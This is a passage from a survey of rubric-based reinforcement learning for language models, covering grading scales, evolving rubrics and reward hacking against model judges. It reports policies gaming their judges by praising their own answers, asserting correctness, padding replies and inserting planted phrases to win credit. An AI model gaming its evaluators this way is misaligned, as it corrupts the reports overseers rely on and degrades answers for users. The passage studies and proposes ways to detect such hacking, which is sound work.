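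*Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) analyses the effect of adding a third grade to pass and fail. It models a pass-or-fail verdict as the result of comparing a hidden score with a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.6 and two bleeding warnings have hidden scores of 0.7 and 0.5. If training moves them to 0.8 and 0.4, neither verdict changes. A "partly met" grade with its own cutoff at 0.45 would reveal the change, because the weaker warning would drop from "partly met" to "not met". Cole tested this by stretching the scores for seven criteria on each of two sets of mathematics and science problems. All 14 changes were visible with three grades but not with pass-or-fail verdicts.

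But this example helps distinguish between answers below the pass mark. Cole's recommended scheme uses grades of 0, 0.5 and 1, so two replies that fully meet a criterion still tie. Separating excellent answers would require a grade above "fully met" or a new criterion.

Cole also points out that no scale can separate real improvement from a flattering or polished style if the style raises the score on every criterion in the same proportions. Cole constructed a mathematical example in which two such policies received identical grades, although their predicted accuracy differed by 18 percentage points. Searches of answers from real training runs found no exact case. The underlying model of scores also fitted the mathematics and science data only roughly and failed on HealthBench, the test closest to the tasks discussed here. The exam-style scoring that Yazdani and colleagues proposed has the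 same difficulty separating style from improvement, because it too treats criteria that rise together as signs of one shared quality.

### Separating answers is not the same as ranking them correctly

A rubric *discriminates* between two answers if it gives them different scores. The ranking is *valid* if the answer with the higher score is really better. Consider two rubrics applied to the same 100 pairs of strong answers:

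| | Rubric A | Rubric B |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 60 | 0 |
| Better answer scores higher | 34 | 55 |
| Worse answer scores higher | 6 | 45 |
| Accuracy if ties count as errors | 34% | 55% |
| Accuracy if ties count as half right | 64% | 55% |

When Rubric A doesn't produce a tie, it ranks the better answer higher 85% of the time. Rubric B never produces a tie, but nearly half of its rankings favor the worse answer. Rubric B still looks much better if ties count as errors. *Chasing the Tail* counted ties that way, so some of its reported rise from 40.3% to 49.2% could come from breaking ties almost at random, though the better HealthBench and PRBench scores suggest that many of the new distinctions were useful.

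Differences in style can be mistaken for differences in quality. *Chasing the Tail* and *RubricHub* both show a model two answers without saying which is better, so the model has to judge which differences matter. Suppose one excellent reply to the warfarin question tells the woman what to do if she has already taken ibuprofen, and another puts its advice under neat headings. A criterion based on either difference would separate the replies, but the one about headings is much easier for a policy to satisfy on every prompt.

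Zhang and colleagues examined their health criteria and found mostly concrete requirements, such as explaining a test result or recommending a particular investigation. Some criteria concerned presentation, including one that requires an answer to separate the diagnosis from the reasoning and any disclaimers. Such a criterion may be reasonable, since clear structure can help a reader, but breaking a tie between two answers doesn't show that it deserves its points.

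Model-written rubrics can rank answers badly when the worse answer looks better. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers. In many of them, the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. Seven model judges picked the better answer 47% to 60% of the time with rubrics they had written themselves, and 73% to 85% of the time with rubrics written by people who had seen the instruction but neither answer.

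In one case, a user asked what 120,000 would yield in savings over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required an answer to notice the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so an answer that assumed a rate of 3% scored clearly higher than the better answer, which asked the user for the rate.

Further rounds of refinement didn't help. Gemini 3 Flash went from 58.0% to 58.2% and GPT-4o mini from 46.7% to 45.7%. This shows that repeated revision can leave a mistaken idea of quality in place, though it isn't a direct test of the method in *Chasing the Tail*, because the judges had derived these rubrics from the instruction rather than from pairs of strong answers.

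A developer can test a new criterion by rewriting the answer that fails it to match the other answer's headings, length and tone, without adding content. If the rewritten answer passes, the criterion rewards presentation. For a broader check, the developer can focus the expert comparisons suggested earlier on pairs of strong answers. At the lawyers' median pace in JudgmentBench, 200 comparisons would take about six and a half hours and be enough to estimate how often the rubrics agree with the experts overall, to within about 7 percentage points. Some of the disagreement may come from the experts, who also make mistakes on close pairs. If they are right only two thirds of the time, even a perfect rubric would agree with them only that often.

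## Revising the rubric while the model trains

*Chasing the Tail* and *RubricHub* finish their rubrics before reinforcement learning begins. A rubric that stays the same during training is a *static rubric*. Its writers can only allow for answers they have read or can imagine, but training produces others. With an *evolving rubric*, a model adds, removes or rewrites criteria during training in response to the policy's latest answers.

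### Why a static rubric ages

Training makes any behaviour that raises the score more common, including behaviour the rubric's writers never considered. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) cites a model that learned during rubric training to praise its own answers, with lines like "The following advice is the most relevant". The praise often led the judge to count the advice as relevant. Someone writing criteria for the warfarin question would be unlikely to think of penalising self-praise, because replies rarely contain it before training.

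In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a single request, for a survey paper about language models that look up documents before answering. The rubric's only criterion was that the answer mention the first paper on the subject. Some answers contained Python code, in one case to load a file of questionnaire responses that nobody had supplied, so the model had apparently taken "survey" to mean a questionnaire. In a parallel run, a second model could add criteria to the rubric. It used them to penalise the irrelevant code, which then became less common. The experiment shows how the problem arises, but it doesn't show how often, because a real rubric would have more than one criterion.

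*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly fixed checks lose their value. In its programming experiments, a second model, the critic, writes test cases meant to expose errors in the policy's code. With the critic frozen, the share of its tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds of training. This was partly because the policy had learned to write simpler or shorter programs that the critic's usual tests didn't catch. When the critic kept training too, the share stayed above 39%.

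### Finding missing criteria by comparing answers

Rezaei and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chemistry question. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers include this and get full marks. One also includes the fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. The other adds that the white solid dissolves slightly in acid, a detail that doesn't help the user. The researchers want the rubric to reward the first addition and discourage the second.

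Their method, OnlineRubrics, looks for such differences at every training step:

1. The current policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and a comparison model writes eight more. The comparison model is either the policy as it was before reinforcement learning or the policy from the previous step.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini reads the answers in pairs, one from each model. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria.
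3. A second pass removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The judge grades the policy's answers on the original criteria and the new ones together, and GRPO uses the result.

As a safeguard, the instructions require o3-mini to base every criterion on one of the two answers, not on its own knowledge. This keeps the criteria close to what the policy writes, but a mistake in an answer can then become a criterion. The limewater example wrongly treats the milky reaction as specific to carbon dioxide, when sulphur dioxide also causes it. A criterion based on that claim would reward a false statement.

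Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for adding criteria. Suppose an answer's true quality is a weighted sum over a complete list of criteria, and the rubric contains only some of them. Let $g$ be the policy update under the complete list and $\hat g$ the update under the rubric. Then

$$\lVert g - \hat g \rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\sum_{j\ \text{missing}} |w_j|$$

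The square root measures how sensitive the probabilities of answers are to the policy's parameters, and the sum is the total points of the missing criteria. If the rubric lacks criteria worth 10 points, finding 5 points' worth halves the largest possible error. But this assumes that every new criterion belongs on the complete list. By the same argument, a spurious criterion worth 5 points adds 5 to the sum.

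The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B in two separate runs, one on 1,500 everyday prompts and the other on 1,864 science and mathematics prompts, all with human-written rubrics. In the table, the GPQA-Diamond scores come from the science and mathematics run, and the rest come from the everyday run. The last row uses the policy from the previous step as the comparison model.

| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
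|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% | 34.7% |
| Human-written rubric | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Plus one general list for every prompt | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% | 36.6% |
| Plus new criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% | 33.6% |
| Plus new criteria from pairs | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% | 38.1% |

Criteria from pairs of answers did better than criteria from single answers on all four measures, so the contrast between two answers seems to help the rubric writer, though the size of the benefit is less clear. On AlpacaEval, the new criteria gained 8.6 points over the human-written rubric but only 2.4 after adjusting for length, so longer answers probably account for much of the raw gain. The general list did about as well as the new criteria on the adjusted measure. The gain on GPQA-Diamond amounts to about four of its 198 questions.

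### One update in DR Tulu

Shao and colleagues developed their method for "deep research", in which a model searches for sources and writes a long answer with citations. They posted it in November 2025 and presented it at the ICML conference in 2026. Before training, a model searches the web or a collection of papers for each question and writes initial criteria from what it finds. Those criteria stay in the rubric throughout. During training, each visit to a question has four steps:

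1. The policy writes eight answers, running its own searches for each one.
2. GPT-4.1 reads the existing rubric, the eight answers and the search results behind them, and writes up to five new criteria. Positive criteria describe strengths that the rubric doesn't cover yet. Negative ones describe faults, such as copying sources word for word to score well on citations.
3. GPT-4.1 mini marks every answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion, and the weighted sum goes to GRPO.
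4. The method then calculates the standard deviation of the marks on each criterion added during training. It deletes those with a standard deviation of zero and keeps at most five of the others, those with the highest values, for the next visit.

GPT-4.1 has information that the policy lacked while writing. For example, if only one of the eight searches found an important study, a new criterion can require that study, and the other seven answers lose marks for missing it.

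This example uses the warfarin question. To keep the table small, it has four replies instead of eight and room for two added criteria instead of five. Each criterion is worth 1 point, except the negative one, which is worth −1.

| Criterion | Origin | A | B | C | D | Standard deviation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of serious bleeding | initial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | kept |
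| Names a safer option | earlier visit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | deleted |
| Asks what other medicines she takes | earlier visit | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | deleted |
| Says what to do if she has already taken ibuprofen | new | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | kept |
| Copies a drug leaflet word for word (−1) | new | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.43 | kept |
| Reward (total divided by 4) | | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | | |
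| Advantage | | 1.17 | 0.65 | −1.43 | −0.39 | | |

With the initial criterion alone, all four replies would tie. The two new criteria now produce most of the differences in score. But the rubric no longer gives credit for asking about other medicines, although only one reply even partly did so. GPT-4.1 may propose that criterion again when the prompt comes up later in training.

### How much the evolution added

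The policy was Qwen3-8B, which first learned to imitate research by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning then ran for 4,000 steps over 70 days.

| Stage | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 53.9 |
| 1,000 steps, Qwen3-8B as judge | 85.3 | 39.7 | 69.2 | 39.1 | 58.3 |
| 1,000 steps, GPT models as judges | 85.8 | 42.2 | 70.2 | 40.1 | 59.6 |
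| 4,000 steps, GPT models as judges | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |

The average rose from 53.9 to 65.6, a gain of 11.7 points. (The four scores in the first row average 54.5, which would make the gain 11.1.) To estimate how much evolving the criteria contributed, Shao and colleagues also trained for 2,500 steps with only the initial, search-based criteria. The average over three of the benchmarks was up to 2 points lower than with evolving criteria. Evolving the criteria therefore explains roughly 2 of the 11 points, less than a fifth of the gain. The gap was still widening, so the share may have been larger by step 4,000, but most of the improvement came from long training on fixed criteria.

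Static rubrics produced only small average gains in shorter training runs. These runs started from an earlier checkpoint that averaged 54.7 across four tests. After 500 steps, the average was 54.8 with one general rubric, 55.6 with criteria that a model wrote from memory, and 56.7 with search-based criteria. The gain from search-based criteria came almost entirely from SQAv2, which has questions about scientific literature and also scores citations. SQAv2 scores rose by 9.4 points and HealthBench scores by 0.4, while scores on the other two tests fell. The runs trained only on questions about scientific literature, which may be why the benefit didn't extend to the other tests.

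When Qwen3-8B both wrote the criteria and judged the answers, the reported average gain after 1,000 steps was 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models. Shao and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't depend on a stronger judge. But most of both gains again came from SQAv2. On the other three benchmarks, the mean gain was 0.8 points with Qwen3-8B and 2.3 with the GPT models, so a stronger judge mattered more than it appears from the overall averages.

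Dropping a check once the policy seems to have mastered it is risky, as one of DR Tulu's separate rewards shows. Shao and colleagues switched off the reward for accurate citations after 650 steps because it had stopped rising and was slow to compute. Citation quality later declined, and they switched the reward back on at step 3,350.

The finished model, DR Tulu, was also tested on 47 questions that medical experts had prepared about 24 disease-causing gene variants, such as whether a treatment might suit a variant. It did much better than Qwen3-8B with the same search tools. GPT-5 and Gemini systems recovered more of the facts the experts expected, but DR Tulu was competitive on the quality of its evidence. These results suggest that the training carries over to a specialised field, but they don't show whether evolving criteria helped, because the comparison had no version trained on a static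 rubric.

### High variance can mean noise

Keeping the criteria with the highest standard deviation favours those that split the answers most evenly. If a share $p$ of the answers meets a yes-or-no criterion, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest when half of them pass. A judge that guesses at random also tends to split the answers evenly. Suppose one criterion, such as "Has the right tone", is so vague that the judge passes each answer with a 50% chance, while seven of eight answers meet a sound criterion. The sound criterion has a standard deviation of 0.33. The vague one has a higher standard deviation whenever between two and six of the eight answers pass, which happens 93% of the time.

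Repeated selection makes this worse. As the policy learns to meet a sound criterion, the criterion's marks vary less and it eventually drops out of the rubric. A noisy criterion whose marks are effectively coin tosses will almost never give all eight replies the same mark, so it can stay in the rubric indefinitely.

DR Tulu's main safeguard is that new criteria can't displace the initial ones. The instructions also tell GPT-4.1 to prefer observable faults and strengths, to be cautious with negative criteria, and to write none if the rubric already covers everything. When a model with web access checked the factual claims in a sample of criteria, those added during training scored 1.00 for accuracy, compared with 0.94 for criteria written from memory. A judge can still apply a factually correct criterion inconsistently.

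*RARE* (2026) tested an adapted version of DR Tulu's rule, without the search stage, on video scripts. The adapted rule averaged 70.37 over four training seeds, compared with 71.98 with static per-prompt rubrics. *RARE* proposes a rival method, but its test shows that an evolving rubric can do worse than a fixed one.

Their own method changes the rubric much less. It replaces a criterion only when all eight scripts get full marks on it, and it replaces at most three at a time. It keeps the rest, including criteria that no script meets, since those may describe a real weakness. The judge then grades the same eight scripts on the new criteria before the policy update. In one example, the original criterion checked whether a script contained the elements the user had asked for. Its replacement checked whether the ending explained the earlier clues, and the eight scripts no longer tied.

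The version whose replacements targeted a flaw in the current scripts did best, averaging 75.80, 3.82 points above the static rubric. The version whose replacements described a desirable quality averaged 73.96. Human raters who didn't know which method had produced which script preferred the flaw-targeting version in 38 of 60 pairs and the static one in 13. The other nine pairs were ties or had no majority.

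This rule stops a noisy new criterion from replacing a sound one that still separates the answers, but it doesn't remove noisy criteria already in the rubric. A criterion becomes eligible for replacement only when all eight scripts get full marks on it, which will hardly ever happen if the judge marks it at random.

The rule can also retire a criterion too early. The researchers later sampled eight new scripts for each of 939 prompts and graded them on criteria that the method had replaced. By the end of training, 90.4% of the scripts still fully met the old criteria. But in about a third of the groups of eight, at least one script didn't, and the current rubric might no longer penalise that failure.

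### When the rubric writer learns too

A model that earns rewards for separating answers could learn to separate them by irrelevant details. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubric*, take this risk deliberately. Their policy plays two roles, writing answers and writing the criteria for judging them, and training improves both. For each prompt, it writes eight answers and four candidate rubrics. Each rubric earns a reward with three main parts:

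- the share of its criteria that pass a check for errors, unsupported requirements and repetition
- a bonus for criteria on which the answers differ
- the correlation between its scores for the eight answers and the average scores from the other rubrics

The third part discourages rubrics that rank answers by some odd feature. But rubrics, like judges, can share the same mistake, so the main safeguards are components that stay fixed during training. A frozen copy of the original policy checks the criteria, a separate frozen model grades the answers, and a base rubric applies throughout.

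The check reduced the share of invalid criteria from 39% to 5%. Three annotators examined the evolved criteria for 20 medical prompts at the end of training. They found 75 of 192 criteria invalid without the check, including 30 that conflicted with the facts, and 8 of 157 invalid with it. Both versions rewarded the rubric writer for separation and agreement, so those two signals alone were not enough to prevent many bad criteria. Without the check, the policy's score on the medical benchmark LLMEval-Med fell from 53.75 to 47.81, below the 49.25 it had scored before reinforcement learning.

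Separating the answers still matters. When Guan and colleagues removed the bonus for doing so, the HealthBench score fell from 45.13 to 38.92, about what a static rubric achieved. Removing the validity check instead lowered the score only to 43.13.

Their comparison also shows how little evolution can achieve without a good rubric writer. These are averages over five benchmarks and three training seeds:

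| Rubric | 8B policy | 14B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 52.90 | 59.05 |
| Evolving, written by an untrained model of the same size | 53.19 | 59.07 |
| Evolving, written by the policy as it learns | 56.28 | 61.13 |

Changing the criteria during training gained at most 0.3 points when the model writing them wasn't trained. A stronger writer helped more. The 8B policy scored 39.53 on HealthBench with the untrained 8B writer, 42.25 with GPT-4.1 as the writer, and 45.13 with EvoRubric. Human raters favored EvoRubric less decisively. On 50 medical prompts, they preferred its answers 42% of the time and those from the untrained-writer version 28% of the time. They found EvoRubric's answers more concise and relevant but somewhat less complete.

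Wu and colleagues rely on an outside check instead of agreement between models. Their critic doesn't write a whole rubric. It names the one thing in an answer most likely to be wrong, and a separate tool checks it. In their biography experiments, the critic picks a factual claim and the tool compares it with Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the policy earns 0. If it is true, the rewards are reversed. Training therefore aims for

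$$\max_{\text{policy}}\;\min_{\text{critic}}\;\mathbb{E}\,[R(x, y, c)]$$

where $R$ is 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ passes check $c$, and 0 otherwise. Against a perfect critic, an answer would earn the reward only if it contained no error at all, so one check could do the work of many.

For eight-sentence biographies, 88.9% of the facts were correct after this training, compared with 86.7% when the tool had checked every claim in training. Training with the critic took 76,800 checks, while checking every claim took 438,949. The safeguard depends on the tool's accuracy, however. When Wu and colleagues replaced the tool's verdicts with random ones, the accuracy of a smaller policy fell from 61.9% to 60.7%. A drug database could confirm that naproxen is unsafe with warfarin, so a critic could usefully point out that error, but no comparable tool can confirm that a reply is needlessly frightening.

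### Reading progress when the target moves

An evolving rubric makes the training reward hard to interpret. In *RARE*, scripts that had full marks on the old criteria averaged 0.82 on the replacements, which targeted flaws. If the method replaces three such criteria in a rubric of six equally weighted ones, the reward for the same scripts falls by 0.09. Someone watching the training curve might think the policy had got worse. Easier criteria could likewise raise the reward without any improvement in the policy.

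The remedy is to measure progress on a fixed test. Rezaei and colleagues scored held-out prompts only on the human-written criteria, and *RARE* used twelve fixed measures. When *RARE* revised a rubric shared by many prompts, it also regraded a sample of existing scripts. It rejected any revision that moved their average reward by more than 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, a limit that rules out only drastic shifts.

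A fixed test can also isolate the effect of a single revision. For each of three types of video, *RARE* took a checkpoint at the first revision of a shared rubric and continued training from it twice, once with the old rubric and once with the new one, using the same prompts in the same order. On a 100-point scale, the models trained with the new rubric scored an average of 0.12 points higher after five steps and 0.79 points higher after 20. This is cleaner evidence than comparing separate training runs, though it covers only three revisions and doesn't test replacing criteria for individual prompts.

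*MetaRubric* (2026) keeps the rubric fixed within each stage of training and revises it only between stages, so rewards within a stage remain comparable. Its revisions may clarify a criterion but not change what it requires. For example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation, and the rubric expects the reply to ask where the patient lives. A reply that only mentions regional differences could pass a criterion worded "considers the patient's location", but should fail one worded "asks for the patient's location". A judge can also pass an answer that lacks the required content. After the researchers deleted that content from answers that had passed, GPT-4o mini still passed 82% of them, so the method makes the judge check that the content is there.

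The researchers accept a new wording only if it brings the judge into closer agreement with a panel of reference judges on held-out answers, and if a separate review finds that the requirement hasn't changed. Weights can shift towards the kinds of criteria the policy fails most often, but only within limits that stop an optional criterion from outweighing an essential one.

On the hardest HealthBench questions, Qwen3-4B scored 13.02 with the full method and 9.85 when the rubric's wording and weights stayed fixed. Ordinary GRPO with a static rubric scored 10.56, so in this test the method's whole advantage over GRPO came from revising the rubric. However, each result comes from a single run, and the Dr. GRPO variant scored 13.28 without revising the rubric.

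The researchers also trained a fresh copy of the model using only the final rubric. It scored 9.04, barely above the untrained model's 8.83 and below the 10.56 from ordinary GRPO. The researchers suggest that criteria suited to the errors of a partly trained policy may be a poor guide for one that is just starting. To repeat such a run, a developer would therefore need to save every version of the rubric and the step at which it took effect.

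## When the score rises and the answers get worse

Two kinds of flaw can let a rubric score rise while the answers get worse. The judge may credit criteria that the answers don't meet, for example by accepting "be careful with painkillers" as a warning about serious bleeding. Or the judge may apply every criterion correctly while the rubric leaves out something that matters. If no criterion discourages padding, a reply can put the bleeding warning after two pages of accurate but unnecessary advice and still get full marks. Both are forms of reward hacking, but the first requires a more accurate judge and the second requires a more complete rubric.

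### Checking the judge against outsiders

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two faults separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub. For each subject, they ran the training twice and changed only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. Three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the trained model's answers, but their grades weren't used in training. Because this panel used the same rubrics as the training judge, any gap between their scores came from the judging.

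Before training, the researchers compared each judge's verdicts with the panel's majority vote on answers to 1,000 prompts in each subject:

| Judge | Subject | Agrees with panel | Credits what the panel rejects | Rejects what the panel credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Strong | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Weak | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |

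Most of the errors were too generous. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) argues that generous errors do more harm in training because they reinforce failures, while strict errors only slow learning. The difference is smaller with GRPO, because wrongly failing a good reply raises the advantage of the worse replies in its group. Even so, a policy can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts, so generous errors can become more common during training in a way that strict errors don't.

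The panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues tested all five models on about 3,200 verdicts by medical experts and about 3,200 by scientists, using a measure that weighs passes and fails equally. The panel members scored 79 to 81 out of 100, the strong judge 80, and the weak judge 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The strong judge therefore matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, and the weak judge was only 4 to 6 points behind. The panel members agreed with one another on 95% to 97% of verdicts, so they probably differ from the experts in some of the same ways.

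### The exploitation rate

To see what training was teaching the policy, the researchers looked only at new credits. Every 25 steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge now credited but hadn't credited at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits that all three panel members reject, weighted by points:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{points newly credited and rejected by the whole panel}}{\text{all points newly credited}}$$

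Suppose the training judge newly credits a reply about warfarin for the bleeding warning (5 points), two signs of internal bleeding (3 points) and the question about other medicines (2 points). The panel accepts the warning. All three members reject the signs, and two reject the question. Only the signs count as exploited, so the rate is 3/10, or 30%. The researchers regard the rate as a conservative estimate because one member's vote to accept a credit is enough to keep it from counting as exploited.

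| Judge in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge's starting rate of 39% is higher than its 10.3% rate of overly generous verdicts in medicine because mistakes are concentrated among new credits. A judge that grades a borderline answer inconsistently will keep producing "new" credits even if the policy doesn't change, so the rise in the rate is better evidence of hacking than its starting level.

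The share of new points that the panel rejects can also rise partly because real improvement slows. If the panel rejects 39 of the policy's 100 new points early on and 26 of 40 later, the rate rises from 39% to 65% even though the number of wrong credits falls. The other results suggest that more than this was happening. Under the weak judge, the score on HealthBench, which was not used in training, rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then slipped to 27.7% by step 450. Under the strong judge, it reached 31.9% and stayed close to that.

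Using a larger policy didn't reduce the exploitation. When the researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

### Three ways to give too much credit

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types. Here is how each type would look in replies to the warfarin question:

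| Judge's error | Share | Criterion | What the reply says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | Names at least two signs of internal bleeding | Mentions black stools and nothing else |
| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | States that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding | "Ibuprofen isn't a good choice for you" |
| Accepts something merely related | 29.4% | Tells her not to take ibuprofen unless the clinician who manages her warfarin agrees | "Always read the label before taking a painkiller" |

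The weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the two made each kind of mistake in nearly the same proportions, which hardly changed during training. A better judge seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often. Even the best models make them. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a coding task whose rubric required the policy to merge repetitive tests. GPT-5.4, one of the panel members above, passed the answer because some tests were merged, overlooking the ones that weren't. In another case, the rubric required output in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an answer in English because the user had written in English.

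Splitting compound criteria, as described earlier, removes many chances for the first error. A developer can address the second by making the judge cite its evidence. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that policies had learned to include claims that their answers were correct, and that the judge sometimes gave them high scores for doing so. The researchers told the judge to ignore such claims and to quote the supporting text for every content criterion it credited. When the judge regraded the answers this way, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

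### An accurate judge can still prefer the worse answer

Mahmoud and colleagues then looked for the second fault in the medical run with the strong judge, where the first fault was smallest. The three panel models compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The judges and the answers were the same both times, so the rubrics caused the reversal.

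In the comparison without rubrics, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The researchers suspect that the rubrics gave too much weight to what answers should include and too little to what they should avoid. A model sorted 12,956 criteria by what they checked. Presence criteria, which reward including something such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which require leaving out something such as a false statement, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, with the largest rise in criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The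 share of absence criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

Such an imbalance is hard to avoid, because a writer can list the facts a good reply contains but not all the ways a reply could mislead. Still, the imbalance hasn't been shown to have caused the decline, because nobody trained a second model on the same prompts with the weights rebalanced. The researchers found smaller declines on HealthBench, where presence criteria hold only 76.1% of the weight, and consider this consistent with their explanation. But they tested the same model there, trained on the same lopsided rubrics, and the judges rating its answers saw no rubric.

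The rubric-free judges weren't neutral either. They were told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. They also rated correctness by the number of false claims, with one or two earning a 5 and three or four earning a 3. The trained model's answers were almost three times as long, at 5,778 characters instead of 2,086. If the same share of claims is false in both, the longer answer contains more false claims and gets a lower mark. This seems to be roughly what happened. As the answers to a prompt met more presence criteria, the number of false claims rose, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The number still matters, because a patient is worse off with three errors than with one.

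Judges that don't see a rubric can also contradict each other. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on similar rubrics, then had two models compare its answers with the untrained model's, without showing them a rubric. On medical questions, both judges favoured the untrained model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66% of the pairs where it picked a winner and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. On creative writing, both almost always favoured the trained model. But on science questions, DeepSeek favoured the untrained model in 1% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%. The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges disagreed about whether the added completeness made up for the lost focus.

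### Noticing it without a panel

An outside panel is expensive to use throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that uses only the policy's own probabilities. At each check, they put the rubric into the policy's prompt and sample ten answers. They then compute how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric in the prompt and without it. If $\ell(y \mid \cdot)$ is the average log-probability per token of answer $y$, $x$ the prompt and $C$ the rubric, the *self-internalization gap* is the average of

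$$\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C)$$

over all sampled answers. It is normally negative, because the policy finds an answer more probable when it can see the rubric that prompted it. Suppose the two log-probabilities are −0.9 and −0.5. The gap is −0.4, so each token is typically $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5 times, as probable with the rubric as without it. As the gap approaches zero, the policy comes closer to writing unprompted what it would write with the rubric in front of it.

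The comparison works only if the answers written with the rubric are good. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel gave them 0.75 to 0.83 throughout training, while the policy's ordinary answers never got above 0.38. (The untrained model already scored 0.75 when it could read the rubric, so most of what training was trying to teach was a matter of knowing what to include.)

In all four runs, the gap rose and fell with the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's score kept rising until the end, or almost the end, of every run, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. In the medical runs with the weak judge, however, stopping at the right moment improved the panel's score only slightly. Across three sizes of policy, stopping when the gap peaked left the panel's score at most 0.13% below its best,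 while stopping when the training judge's score peaked left it 0.45% to 1.81% below.

This signal can't detect the second fault because it measures how closely the policy follows the rubric. It shows no problem when a policy closely follows an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap was still closing at the end, even though the panel preferred the original model when judging without the rubric.

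### Planting a known weakness

In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly when the hacking began or which of the judge's weaknesses the policy found. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL in which they know both. One judge grades normally. A second looks for a single irrelevant feature, and the policy's reward is

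$$R = R_{\text{normal}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The features were certain favoured words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular layout. Hacking begins when the two scores drift apart and the planted feature becomes common among the high-scoring answers.

Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the planted weakness in six of eight runs. It found the blessings by step 68 in the health run, but took 460 and 478 steps to find self-praise. A run that shows no exploitation after 400 steps may therefore still develop it later. The model discovered a feature sooner if good answers were likely to contain it early in training. A late discovery could still do the most damage. Normal training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the reward for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

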